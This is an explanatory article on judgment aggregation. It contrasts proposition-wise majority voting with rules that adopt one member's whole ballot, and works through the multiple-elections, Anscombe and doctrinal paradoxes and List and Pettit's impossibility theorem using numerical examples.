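# Relation-wise and profile-wise aggregation of judgments: why a group's answer can be no member's answer

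## What are the two ways of combining several people's judgments?

Judgment aggregation is the branch of social choice theory that studies how a group can combine its members' answers to several connected questions into one set of answers. Courts face this task when judges must settle both the facts of a case and the verdict, as do committees, expert panels and voters in a referendum with several questions. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager prompted much of the modern work with the doctrinal paradox, a court case from their 1986 paper in which the majority votes on separate points conflict with the majority vote on the verdict. According to *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009), List and the philosopher Philip Pettit introduced the first formal model in 2002.

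A group can settle each question separately, usually by majority vote, and combine the winning answers. Or it can adopt all of one member's answers. The two methods tend to give the same result when members mostly agree, but they can differ in a vote on just three building projects.

### Three members, three projects

The example comes from a talk by the computer scientist Ulle Endriss (2014), *Voting as Selection of the Most Representative Voter*. Three members of a group must decide whether to fund a museum, a school and a metro. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no:

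| | Museum | School | Metro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the three questions is a *proposition*, often called an "issue" in papers. A *judgment set*, or "ballot" in a vote, is one member's answers to all the questions, such as member 1's (1,1,0). The *profile* is the list of all the members' judgment sets, and an *aggregation rule* is any procedure that takes a profile and returns a set of answers for the group.

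Members 1 and 2 want the museum, members 1 and 3 want the school, and members 2 and 3 want the metro. Each project passes by two votes to one, so the *majority outcome*, the set formed by the majority answer on each proposition, is (1,1,1), and the group funds all three. No member submitted that set, because each voted for two projects and against one.

Now suppose there is money for at most two projects. This is a *constraint*, a rule linking the propositions that every member's judgment set obeys. Of the eight possible judgment sets on three yes/no propositions, the budget rules out only (1,1,1). The majority outcome is (1,1,1), so it breaks the constraint even though every member obeys it. A *consistent set* is a judgment set that obeys the constraint, whether or not any member holds it.

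Some constraints are more rigid than a budget. "The defendant is liable exactly when there was a contract and a breach" is a point of legal doctrine, and "if p is true and p implies q, then q is true" is a point of logic. A plan to build a museum, a school and a metro breaks no such rule, but it costs too much. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment aggregation under constraints*, use a similar budget limit, under which a government can't raise spending on education, healthcare and defence all at once. They argue for stating constraints openly because people often dispute which ones apply. The same set of answers can be consistent under one constraint and inconsistent under another. If a donor paid for a third project, (1,1,1) would become consistent without anybody changing a vote. The group could even treat the budget limit as a further proposition and vote on whether it should bind them.

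### What kind of answer the group can end up with

The group may end up with a set of judgments that some member holds, such as (1,1,0), though members 2 and 3 will each disagree with part of it.

The group may instead end up with a consistent set that nobody holds. Suppose the three members fund a project only if all of them vote for it. No project gets all three votes, so the group's answer is (0,0,0), fund nothing. The budget permits this, but every member voted for two projects. Before the budget limit was added, the majority result (1,1,1) was also a consistent set that nobody held. *Equilibrium Refinement through Negotiation in Binary Voting* (2014) treats majority voting as one of a family of quota rules, which accept a proposition when it reaches a fixed number of yes votes. That number is just over half the members for majority voting and all of them for unanimity.

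The group may instead end up with an inconsistent set, as it does when it votes by majority and has money for only two projects. No member holds such a set, because every member's set obeys the constraint.

These last two cases raise different problems. If the group's set is consistent but no member holds it, members might object that no one proposed the combination or that it suits nobody very well, but they can still act on it. If the set is inconsistent, they can't act on it until somebody strikes a project off the list. The vote totals don't help choose which one, since each project got two votes.

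### Copying one member

A *representative-voter rule* always returns the whole judgment set of some member. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) formally defines it as a rule where, for every profile, there is an individual whose input is the rule's output. That individual can change from one profile to the next, so the rule might copy member 1 for one profile and member 3 for another, depending on who best reflects the group. A dictatorship copies the same person whatever the others say, so every dictatorship is a representative-voter rule, but most representative-voter rules aren't dictatorships.

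A rule that copies one member's whole set of judgments can't return an inconsistent set, because each member's set obeys the constraint. This holds for any constraint.

Choosing whom to copy is harder. The three-member vote is symmetrical, so any choice requires a tie-break. Larger groups usually provide more basis for choosing. In *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter*, Endriss and Grandi divide 41 voters unequally among the same three ballots: 20 submit (0,1,1), 10 submit (1,0,1) and 11 submit (1,1,0). The majority outcome is still (1,1,1), by 21 votes to 20 on the first project, 31 to 10 on the second and 30 to 11 on the third. A rule that copies the most common ballot returns (0,1,1) without a tie-break.

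Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that a group can apply the criterion "most common answer" in either way. It can take the most common answer to each proposition, which they call the issuewise plurality rule, or the most common complete set of answers, which they call the global plurality rule. In an example with 41 voters, the first rule gives (1,1,1) and the second gives (0,1,1).

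A group can also combine complete sets of judgments without copying a particular member. *A non-proposition-wise variant of majority voting for aggregating judgments* proposes "holistic" majority voting, which aggregates judgments as a block and returns only those that a majority of members accept. This also guards against inconsistency, but it can leave the group without a complete answer. In the three-member vote, no complete set has more than one supporter.

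### The names for the two methods

A *proposition-wise rule* settles each proposition using only the members' answers to that proposition. Majority voting on each project is the standard example. Most of the literature says "proposition-wise" or "issue-wise", and "relation-wise" means the same thing. The term "relation-wise" makes most sense for rankings, which consist of relations between pairs of options. Somebody who ranks option a above b and b above c has in effect answered yes to three propositions: a ranks above b, b ranks above c, and a ranks above c. A group that votes on these one at a time is working relation by relation. The constraint is that its answers must together form a ranking without cycles.

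"Profile-wise" aggregation, the opposite of "relation-wise", takes one person's answers whole. The name can mislead because "profile" here means a single person's answers, while in judgment aggregation it means the list of everyone's judgment sets. In that technical sense, every rule takes a profile as its input, including majority voting. The term "representative-voter rule" avoids the ambiguity.

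### Majority, median and average

A majority vote needs a yes/no question. A panel estimating next year's national income can't easily decide by majority, since every member may name a different figure, but it can take the median or average of the figures. When yes/no answers are written as 1 and 0, the majority vote, the median and the average are closely related.

In the museum example, the members answered 1, 1 and 0. In ascending order these are 0, 1, 1, so the middle value is 1, which is also the majority answer. The same holds for any odd number of members n. The middle place in the ordered list is number (n+1)/2 from either end, and its value is 1 exactly when at least (n+1)/2 members, the smallest possible majority, answered 1. So the majority outcome is identical to the *proposition-wise median*, the set that takes the middle answer separately on each proposition. The longer name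 avoids confusion, because Dietrich and List's 2026 paper calls this method the "median rule", a name other papers give to a different method.

The average of 1, 1 and 0 is 2/3, the share of members who voted yes. In the 41-voter version, the averages are 21/41, 31/41 and 30/41 (about 0.51, 0.76 and 0.73). Unlike the median, they show that the first project passed by only one vote while the second passed easily. But the group must round an average such as 0.51 to decide whether to build a museum, and rounding at one half gives the majority answer again.

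The match can fail when the group has an even number of members. If four members split two against two, the ordered list is 0, 0, 1, 1, which has two middle values, 0 and 1. Dietrich and List mention a few ways to choose between them, such as always taking the lower value or picking at random, but each has a drawback. Always taking the lower value, for instance, favors no.

### Hamming distance

The usual measure of how much two judgment sets differ is the *Hamming distance*, the number of propositions on which they disagree. Members 1 and 2, with (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), agree on the museum and disagree on the school and the metro, so the distance between them is 2. Every other pair in the group is also at distance 2.

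The sum of the distances from a possible group answer to each member's ballot measures how badly that answer fits the group. The set (1,1,1) is at distance 1 from each ballot, for a total of 3. Each member's ballot is at distance 0 from itself and 2 from each of the others, for a total of 4. So (1,1,1), which nobody submitted, fits the group better than any submitted ballot.

The same is true beyond this example, because the majority answer on each proposition is the one the fewest members disagree with. Endriss and Grandi note that when there is no constraint, choosing the set with the smallest total distance is the same as majority voting.

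The budget limit removes (1,1,1), leaving seven consistent sets. The distance rule picks the one with the fewest total disagreements with the ballots. Each of the three ballots has a total of 4, funding a single project has a total of 5, and funding nothing has a total of 6, so the rule returns one of the members' ballots. Its total is one more than that of (1,1,1). The gap is also one in the 41-voter version, where (1,1,1) has a total of 41 and (0,1,1) has a total of 42.

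### Independence

Proposition-wise rules satisfy *independence*, which representative-voter rules normally violate. Independence requires the group's answer to a proposition to depend only on the members' answers to that proposition. The museum column alone should determine whether the group funds the museum. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, observe that committees and referendums normally work this way. A voter would probably be surprised to learn that the decision on the museum had depended on what people thought of the metro.

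Under a representative-voter rule, the group's answer on the museum can change even when no member's answer on it does. Suppose the group adopts the most common ballot and breaks ties by adopting the ballot of member 3, the chair. The three original ballots are all different, so the group adopts member 3's, (0,1,1), and the museum gets no money. If member 2 then swaps their answers on the school and the metro, their ballot becomes (1,1,0), the same as member 1's. The group adopts that ballot and the museum gets its money, though the members' votes on the museum are still yes, yes, no.

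Majority voting funds the museum two to one in both cases. After member 2's change, the full majority outcome is (1,1,0), the same as under the representative-voter rule.

The two families of rules overlap. A dictatorship satisfies independence, since the group's answer on the museum is always the dictator's, and it always returns one member's whole set of judgments.

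## Why can the combined answer match nobody's, and how badly can it fit the group?

The three members who voted on a museum, a school and a metro ended up with (1,1,1), a set that none of them had submitted. This can happen because majority voting uses only the totals for each proposition. It makes no difference which members cast the votes. Here are three groups with the same totals:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
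|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | (1,1,0) | (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) |
| Member 2 | (1,0,1) | (1,1,0) | (1,1,1) |
| Member 3 | (0,1,1) | (0,0,1) | (0,0,0) |
| Yes votes per project | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Members who hold (1,1,1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Group A is the museum group. Group C has two members who want everything and one who wants nothing. The two groups have quite different opinions, but majority voting must give both the same answer.

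Each project got a single no vote, which any of the three members could have cast, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible profiles. In 6 of them the no votes come from three different members, and nobody's votes match the outcome. One member's votes match it in 18 profiles, and two members' votes match it in the other 3. If all 27 profiles are equally likely given the totals, the chance that the outcome matches nobody's votes is 6/27, or about 22%. Real opinions tend to cluster, so that figure is only a rough guide.

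*The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole* (Saari and Sieberg, 2001) develops a geometric method for finding every profile compatible with given votes on separate initiatives or on a single bundled bill, and uses it to compute how likely each split of the voters is. Saari and Sieberg trace the odd results to "an unanticipated loss of available information". They find the same loss behind Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in every part of the data disagrees with the pattern in the whole, and behind Arrow's theorem that no way of combining rankings is fully satisfactory. If they are right, an outcome that nobody chose need not mean that the voters were confused, because the count drops the information in their ballots about which answers went together.

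### When somebody must hold the outcome

Suppose every combination of answers is consistent. If the group votes on only two yes/no propositions and each has a strict majority, at least one member's ballot matches the majority outcome. More than half the members gave the winning answer to the first proposition and more than half gave the winning answer to the second, so at least one member gave both.

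If 101 members vote 51 to 50 in favor of each of two proposals, the two majorities may share only one member, with 50 others voting for only the first proposal and 50 for only the second.

For m propositions, the same reasoning requires larger majorities. Suppose the majority on every proposition is more than (m−1)/m of the n members. Then fewer than n/m members dissent on each proposition, so there are fewer than n dissenting votes in total. At least one member therefore never dissents and agrees with the majority on everything. The threshold is two-thirds for three propositions, three-quarters for four and 90% for ten.

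A lower threshold would not be enough. In group A each majority is exactly two-thirds, and the three dissents come from three different members. The same construction works for any m, with m members who each dissent on a different proposition. Smaller majorities can still produce an outcome that many people hold, as in group C, but they can't guarantee it.

The guarantee can fail even with two propositions if there are ties. If one member votes (1,0), another votes (0,1) and the group settles every tie the same way, the result is (1,1) or (0,0), which neither member chose. *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 2003) proves that with three or more propositions, or an even number of voters, no rule that treats voters alike and applies the same procedure to each proposition always returns somebody's ballot. With two propositions and an odd number of voters,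 majority voting is the only such rule that does. Requiring unanimity, for example, fails with the ballots (1,0), (1,0) and (0,1), because neither proposition passes and nobody voted (0,0).

### The paradox of multiple elections

Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) gave the phenomenon its usual name in *The paradox of multiple elections*. They apply the name to cases where the winning combination gets the fewest votes of all possible combinations, or ties for the fewest. They also proved that the Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, is a special case.

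An earlier version of the paper by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker uses American elections as its main illustration. Thirteen voters each choose a Democrat (D) or a Republican (R) for president, senator and representative, so RDD means a Republican president and Democrats in the other two offices. The table sorts the eight possible ballots by how much they agree with RDD.

| Offices in agreement with RDD | Ballots | Voters |
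|---|---|---|
| 3 | RDD | 0 |
| 2 | DDD, RRD, RDR | 3 each |
| 1 | DDR, DRD, RRR | 1 each |
| 0 | DRR | 1 |

The Republican wins the presidency by 7 votes to 6, and the Democrats win the other two offices by the same margin. So RDD wins, although it's the only combination that nobody chose. It wins because nine voters agree with it on two of the three offices. Brams and colleagues call this indirect, or incoherent, support, as opposed to direct, or coherent, support from voters who chose the whole combination.

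Brams and colleagues measure the two kinds of support with a points system. Each ballot gives a combination one point for every office where they agree and takes away one point for every office where they differ. With three offices, a ballot therefore adds 3 points to its own combination and subtracts 3 from the opposite one. Brams and colleagues prove that the combination with the most points is always the majority outcome, because it also has the smallest total Hamming distance from the ballots.

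RDD scores 9 − 3 − 3 = 3 points. Its direct support is −3, because nobody voted for RDD and one person voted for its opposite, DRR. Its indirect support is +6. The runner-up, DDD, has +6 from direct support and −5 from indirect support, for a total of 1. Counting office by office, the group therefore prefers RDD, which many voters partly support, to DDD, which three voters chose.

In a three-office race, the paradox can occur only if each of the three combinations that differ from the winner in a single office gets more votes than its opposite, so split-ticket voting in only one or two directions won't produce it. Here, each of the three beats its opposite by 3 to 1.

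Brams and colleagues give an example with four offices and 11 voters. Two voters choose each of DDDR, DDRD, DRDD and RDDD, and three choose RRRR. Democrats win every office by 6 votes to 5, so DDDD wins even though nobody voted for it, while its exact opposite, RRRR, is the most common ballot. Brams and colleagues call this a complete reversal.

DDDD fits the group better than it seems to, at least if all the offices matter equally. Eight of the 11 voters agree with it on three of the four offices. RRRR, the most popular ticket, matches the other three voters completely but gives these eight only one office each. Brams and colleagues are similarly cautious about their 13-voter case, claiming only that RDD is nobody's first choice if people vote sincerely, not that most voters would prefer one of the more popular combinations.

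### Ballots from California and Congress

In November 1990, California voters faced 28 statewide propositions. In Los Angeles County, 11 won a majority and 17 lost. Brams and colleagues analyzed the images of about 1.8 million ballots from the county and found that nobody there had voted for that combination.

This is weak evidence of a problem with voting, and they say it is no great surprise. Twenty-eight yes/no questions allow about 268 million combinations, so more than 99% of them had to go unused however people voted. The overlap argument would guarantee a matching ballot only if every majority exceeded 27/28, or about 96%. Also, between 7.1% and 16.3% of voters left any given proposition blank, and anyone who skipped even one couldn't match the winning combination.

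The most common ballots wouldn't have been attractive substitutes either. Voters most often left all 28 propositions blank (1.75%) or voted no on all of them (1.72%). The fifth most common ballot, cast by 0.29% of voters, followed all of the Los Angeles Times's recommendations.

Three of the propositions make a better test, since three questions allow only eight combinations. All three asked voters to approve bonds for environmental purposes: $742 million to buy redwood forests (Proposition 130), $340 million for water projects (148) and $437 million for parks and recreation (149). Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, report the full count:

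| Ballot (130, 148, 149) | Voters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YYY | 430,807 | 25.8% |
| NNN | 422,916 | 25.3% |
| YNN | 129,729 | 7.8% |
| NYY | 128,153 | 7.7% |
| YNY (the majority outcome) | 99,176 | 5.9% |
| NYN | 64,102 | 3.8% |
| NNY | 54,629 | 3.3% |
| YYN | 49,604 | 3.0% |

The remaining voters left at least one of the three blank. The county's majorities approved the forest and park bonds and rejected the water bond, a combination that came fifth out of eight. Brams and colleagues call it a dubious compromise. They tried two other methods that count whole combinations and credit a partly blank ballot to every combination it fits, and both gave YYY.

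The case for YYY is weaker than it looks in the table. The water bond lost by about 27,000 votes among nearly 1.7 million voters, and if it had passed, the majority outcome would have been YYY. A quarter of the voters also wanted no bonds at all, and YNY passes one fewer than YYY.

Whether the county would have preferred YYY to YNY depends on preferences that the ballots don't record. A voter might like either of two bond issues but worry about the state's credit rating if both pass. That voter wants to say yes to the first only if the second fails, but must vote on both without knowing either result. Brams and colleagues call such preferences dependent. Of the 24 ways to rank the four possible outcomes of two propositions without ties, 8 are free of dependence. With three propositions, only 384 of the 40,320 rankings are. These counts treat every ranking as equally likely, which Brams and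 colleagues concede is surely wrong for the environmental bonds. Most people who voted YYY or NNN probably had fairly independent preferences. This problem is separate from the one Saari and Sieberg identified, because the information is already missing from the ballots before they are counted. For two or three related propositions, Brams and colleagues would let voters approve or rank whole packages.

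The third case is the US House of Representatives in 1993, which passed President Clinton's budget in August and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in November. Only 18% of members voted for both. Another 36% supported NAFTA alone, 32% the budget alone and 14% neither, so the combination that passed was the third most common of the four. By the overlap argument, at least about 4% had to support both, since the budget got roughly 50% of the votes and NAFTA 54%. Different coalitions passed the two bills. The budget was backed by 84% of Democrats and no Republicans, and NAFTA by 40% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans. It's hard to call this a malfunction, since each bill had a majority behind it.

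Evidence from federal elections is weaker because individual ballots weren't available. Brams and colleagues instead treated congressional districts as voters. In 1976 Democrats won the presidency, Senate and House, which was also the most common combination among the districts, at 40.8%. In 1980 Republicans won the presidency and the Senate but not the House, a combination that ranked fourth, at 14.3%. In ten comparisons of two offices at a time between 1976 and 1992, the winning combination was the most common one eight times and ranked second twice. Brams and colleagues suspect that grouping people by district or state hides many split tickets, so the paradox could be more common among individual voters than among districts or states.

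### When everybody would prefer the opposite

A combination that nobody chose might be a reasonable compromise, but it can also be worse for every member than its exact opposite. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver show this with the same three ballots as the museum vote. A ballot records a member's favorite combination but not how much each proposition matters to them. Suppose each member gains 1 unit of benefit from each of the two projects they want and loses 3 units if the group funds the one they oppose. The majority outcome (1,1,1) funds all three projects and gives every member 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Funding nothing, (0,0,0), gives everyone 0, so all three members would prefer it.

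Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if no alternative is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The majority outcome in this example isn't Pareto optimal. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver prove that a rule guarantees Pareto optimal outcomes, however strongly members feel about each proposition, exactly when it always returns some member's ballot. They assume that each ballot is the member's favorite combination, and that a member who wants a proposition to pass wants it whatever happens to the other propositions.

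In one half of the proof, the outcome is somebody's ballot. It is then that person's favorite, so any change makes that person worse off. In the other half, the outcome is nobody's ballot, so every member disagrees with it on at least one proposition. The ballots don't rule out that each member cares more about that proposition than about all the rest together, in which case every member prefers the opposite outcome.

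This result favors representative-voter rules, though Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. A dictator's favorite outcome always satisfies it, even if everybody else hates that outcome. The risk that proposition-wise voting violates it also depends on members caring more about some propositions than others. If members care equally about all propositions and rank outcomes by Hamming distance from their own ballots, the majority outcome is always Pareto optimal. An alternative that was closer to somebody's ballot and no further from anybody's would have a smaller total distance, but the majority outcome already has the smallest total possible. Özkal-Sanver and Sanver leave open how often violations occur.

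### Anscombe's paradox

Even when everybody cares equally about every proposition, the majority outcome can leave most members dissatisfied. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described the problem in 1976. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, illustrate it with five voters and three independent issues:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Agreements with (1,1,1) |
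|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

Each issue passes by three votes to two, so the result is (1,1,1). But voters 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with it on two of the three issues. If the group held a final vote on the whole package, and each voter supported it only if they agreed with more than half of it, (1,1,1) would lose by three to two. The opposite package, (0,0,0), would win by the same margin.

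This failure differs from the paradox of multiple elections. Two of the five voters hold (1,1,1) exactly, yet it would lose a final vote. In the museum group, nobody holds (1,1,1), but all three members agree with two-thirds of it and would pass it unanimously. Matching a member's ballot is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome to win a final vote.

The majority outcome is still the closest to the five ballots overall, with 9 agreements out of a possible 15, against 6 for (0,0,0). But it matches all the votes of voters 4 and 5 and only one of the three votes cast by each of the others. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer also read the table as a contest between two parties for three seats in government. Party 1 takes all three if people vote seat by seat, but party 0 wins if they must choose one party to fill every seat.

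The paradox can't occur when majorities are large enough. In 1983 the mathematician Carl Wagner proved the rule of three-fourths, which says that if the winning side averages at least three-quarters of the votes across all the propositions, at most half the members can disagree with the outcome on more than half the propositions. To see why, suppose n members vote on m propositions, giving nm answers. An average majority of at least three-quarters means that at most nm/4 of these answers disagree with the outcome. But if more than n/2 members each disagreed on more than m/2 propositions, there would be more than nm/4 disagreements, which is a contradiction.

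The threshold can't be much lower. Suppose 101 members vote on 101 propositions. Fifty agree with the majority on everything, and the other 51 each disagree on 51 propositions, with the disagreements spread evenly. Every proposition then passes with at least 74% of the vote, and the average is about 74.5%. Yet the 51 dissenters, a majority of the members, disagree with the outcome on most propositions.

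Three-quarters is hard to reach in a contested vote, and none of the three environmental bonds in Los Angeles County came near it. Other conditions also rule out the paradox. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer cite a result by Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé that it can't occur if no two voters differ on more than about 41% of the issues. Laffond and Lainé's other condition, called single-switch, requires that the issues can be ordered, for example from left to right, so that every voter approves an unbroken run of issues from one end. The group may first reword some issues as their negations.

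That condition also excludes a milder problem, Ostrogorski's paradox, in which the majority outcome loses a head-to-head vote against some other proposal, not necessarily its opposite. Suppose the five-voter example has a fourth issue that everybody supports. The majority outcome (1,1,1,1) no longer loses to (0,0,0,0), because voters 1, 2 and 3 now agree with each proposal on two issues and have no preference. But it loses three to two to (0,0,0,1), which keeps the fourth issue and reverses the other three.

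*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives a fast test for the single-switch condition, but shows that randomly chosen ballots almost never satisfy it when there are many voters and issues. The paper also gives a simpler check: if every issue has a majority of at least three-quarters, no proposal can beat the majority outcome. This is because members comparing two proposals need only look at the issues on which they differ, and Wagner's rule applies to any such subset.

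### How far the group must move to win a final vote

If the majority outcome would lose a final vote, the group might look for the nearest proposal that would win one. Some winning proposal always exists. Any member who opposes a proposal supports its opposite, so at least one of the two has the support of at least half the group. It is harder to find a winning proposal that stays close to what majorities wanted on the separate propositions.

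Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022), in *The Price of Majority Support*, proved that there is always a proposal that agrees with the majority on just over half of the propositions and has the support of at least half the members. With m propositions, it agrees with the majority on (m+1)/2 of them, rounded up, which is two when m is three. A member who agrees with exactly half of a proposal counts as a supporter.

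The proof for three propositions works by adding up points. Suppose the majority answers yes on each. Four proposals agree with the majority on at least two propositions: (1,1,1), (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). Each member adds 3 points for supporting (1,1,1) and 1 point for each of the other three they support.

| Yes answers on the ballot | Supports (1,1,1)? | How many of the other three it supports | Points |
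|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | no | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | yes | 3 | 6 |

Every ballot produces two points per yes answer. Since yes has a majority on each proposition, the n members give at least 3n/2 yes answers, and so at least 3n points. But if fewer than half the members supported each of the four proposals, the total would be below 3n. So at least one proposal is supported by at least half the group. In the five-voter example, four voters support (1,1,0) and only voter 3 opposes it.

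The guarantee can't be improved. Suppose 17 members vote on nine propositions. Eight say yes to everything, and the other nine each say yes to a different single proposition. Yes wins each proposition by 9 to 8. But the nine single-yes members, who form a majority, all oppose any proposal with six or more yeses, so a proposal can match the majorities on at most five of the nine propositions without being voted down.

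Siding with the minority on four propositions loses little in this example, because every majority is by a single vote. Fritsch and Wattenhofer therefore used a second measure, the total number of agreements between a proposal and all the members' answers. In the five-voter case, the majority outcome has 9 agreements and (1,1,0) has 8. For three propositions, they proved that some majority-supported proposal always has at least five-sixths as many agreements as the majority outcome. For large numbers of propositions, they computed an upper bound of about 79% on this guarantee, and their lower bound is within 11 percentage points of that.

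Constantinescu and Wattenhofer gave a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm that finds a suitable proposal at the guaranteed distance. They treat members who agree with exactly half of a proposal as abstaining, and show that supporters will strictly outnumber opponents unless the group is evenly split on every issue. They also proved that deciding whether an even closer proposal would survive a vote is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for every case would yield fast methods for a large class of problems with none known so far.

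All these guarantees assume that every proposition matters equally. Baharav and colleagues dropped that assumption and found that little changes if all members assign the same weights to the propositions. There is always a proposal that survives a vote and agrees with the majority outcome on more than half of the total weight.

The guarantee fails if members weigh the propositions differently. In an example that follows Baharav and colleagues' construction, 21 members vote on two propositions. Ten members vote (1,1) and put 88% of their weight on the first proposition. Eleven vote (0,1) and put about 73% of theirs on it. Yes wins the first proposition by weight, because 10 × 0.88 = 8.8 is more than 11 × 0.727 = 8.0. But the eleven are a majority, and each puts most of their weight on the first proposition, so they oppose any proposal with a yes on it. Any proposal that survives a vote must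 therefore have a no on the first proposition, which carries 80% of the group's average weight. Baharav and colleagues show that two different sets of weights are enough to push this figure as close to 100% as one likes.

The conflict arises because the vote on the first proposition gives more influence to members who care more about it, while the final vote counts everyone equally. With a simple headcount on the first proposition, the eleven would have won both times.

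## When does the combined answer contradict itself, and when is it safe?

A group can still carry out a majority outcome that would lose a final vote. But when a constraint links the propositions, majority voting can produce a set that the group cannot carry out, like the three projects that members approved on a budget for two. The best-known example comes from the law.

### Three judges and a contract

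Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under legal doctrine, the defendant is liable exactly when there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q), so the verdict depends on whether "p and q" is true.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p: valid contract | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| q: breach | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| p and q: liable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

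Every judge applies the doctrine correctly, but the majority outcome, (1,1,0), is that there was a contract, the defendant breached it, and the defendant isn't liable.

Kornhauser and Sager published the case in 1986 and asked which votes a court should count. The defendant wins by two to one if the judges vote only on the verdict, but loses if they vote on the contract and the breach and then apply the doctrine to the results. Kornhauser named this conflict the doctrinal paradox in 1992, though List notes that Vacca had given a similar example in 1921.

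In 2001 Pettit extended the problem to any group that reasons together and called it the discursive dilemma. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, points out that Pettit also shifted the emphasis from the conflict between two procedures to the contradiction among the answers the group accepts. On this view, it no longer matters which answers are reasons and which are conclusions. Mongin concedes that this may oversimplify legal cases, where the contract and the breach are grounds for the verdict, but the shift made a general theory possible.

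The contradiction can arise even when everybody agrees on the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will vote for the sacrifice only if three conditions hold: the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Their answers are (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,0), the same ballots as in the museum vote. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the sacrifice, yet a majority accepts each of the conditions that together would justify it.

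The votes do not have to take place on the same day, either. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defense spending. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If a majority opposes that, the party will have to revise a position it has already announced.

### Voting cycles have the same form

In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet found that majority preferences over three options can form a cycle. *Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, 2016) recasts the problem as a set of yes/no judgments. Ann ranks the options a, b, c from best to worst, Bob ranks them c, a, b, and Chloé ranks them b, c, a.

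| | a above b | b above c | a above c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloé | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ann, Bob and Chloé give the same answers as judges 1, 2 and 3. The group puts a above b, b above c, and c above a, so it has no best option.

The judges' and voters' cases differ only in which judgment sets are consistent. Of the eight possible sets, legal doctrine allows four: (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). The rule that a ranking can't be circular allows six, all but (1,1,0) and (0,0,1). If each of three members independently held any consistent set with equal probability, the combined answer would contradict itself in 6 of 64 profiles for the judges, or about 9%, and in 12 of 216 for the voters, or about 6%. Real judges hear the same evidence, so their judgments aren't independent and these figures are only a rough guide.

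### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

It might seem that a better rule than majority voting would solve the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can meet four conditions at once if the group votes on p, q and "p and q". Giving up any one of the conditions makes a rule possible:

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that meets only the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every profile of complete, consistent judgment sets | Majority voting, used only for profiles where it gives a consistent result |
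| Anonymity | The result stays the same if members swap judgment sets | A dictatorship |
| Systematicity | The group's answer to a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition | Voting on p and q and deducing the verdict |
| Collective rationality | The group's own set is complete and consistent | Accepting only what all members accept |

Endriss gives a short proof for an odd number of members, n. Suppose (n−1)/2 members accept both p and q, one accepts only p, one accepts only q, and the other (n−3)/2 accept neither. When n is three, this is the example of the three judges. Each of the propositions p, q and "not both" then has (n+1)/2 supporters. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts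 itself. If it accepts none, it must accept their opposites, "not p", "not q" and "both", which also contradict each other.

A simpler conflict arises when half the members accept p and half reject it. Then p and "not p" have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

The proof does not depend on a particular threshold, so it covers any rule based on counting supporters, including a two-thirds rule and even a rule that sides with the minority.

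### What later theorems add

Systematicity combines independence and neutrality. Independence means that the group's answer on a proposition, such as whether there was a contract, can depend only on what members think about that proposition. Neutrality means that the group must use the same standard for every proposition. A court that requires a simple majority to find a contract but unanimity to find a breach violates neutrality, but it still settles each proposition separately. A rule is therefore proposition-wise if it satisfies independence, even if it violates neutrality.

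Mongin sees little to recommend systematicity except that many voting rules satisfy it. Independence is easier to defend because it prevents whoever draws up the list of propositions (the *agenda*) from changing the group's answer to one proposition by adding or removing others. Most later theorems therefore keep independence and drop neutrality.

If we give up anonymity instead, only dictatorships meet List and Pettit's other three conditions, as Pauly and van Hees proved in 2006. Endriss and List's method for proving such results shows why. Suppose the group votes on p, q and "p and q". Call a set of members a winning coalition if the group accepts a proposition whenever exactly those members accept it. Under systematicity, the same coalitions win on every proposition.

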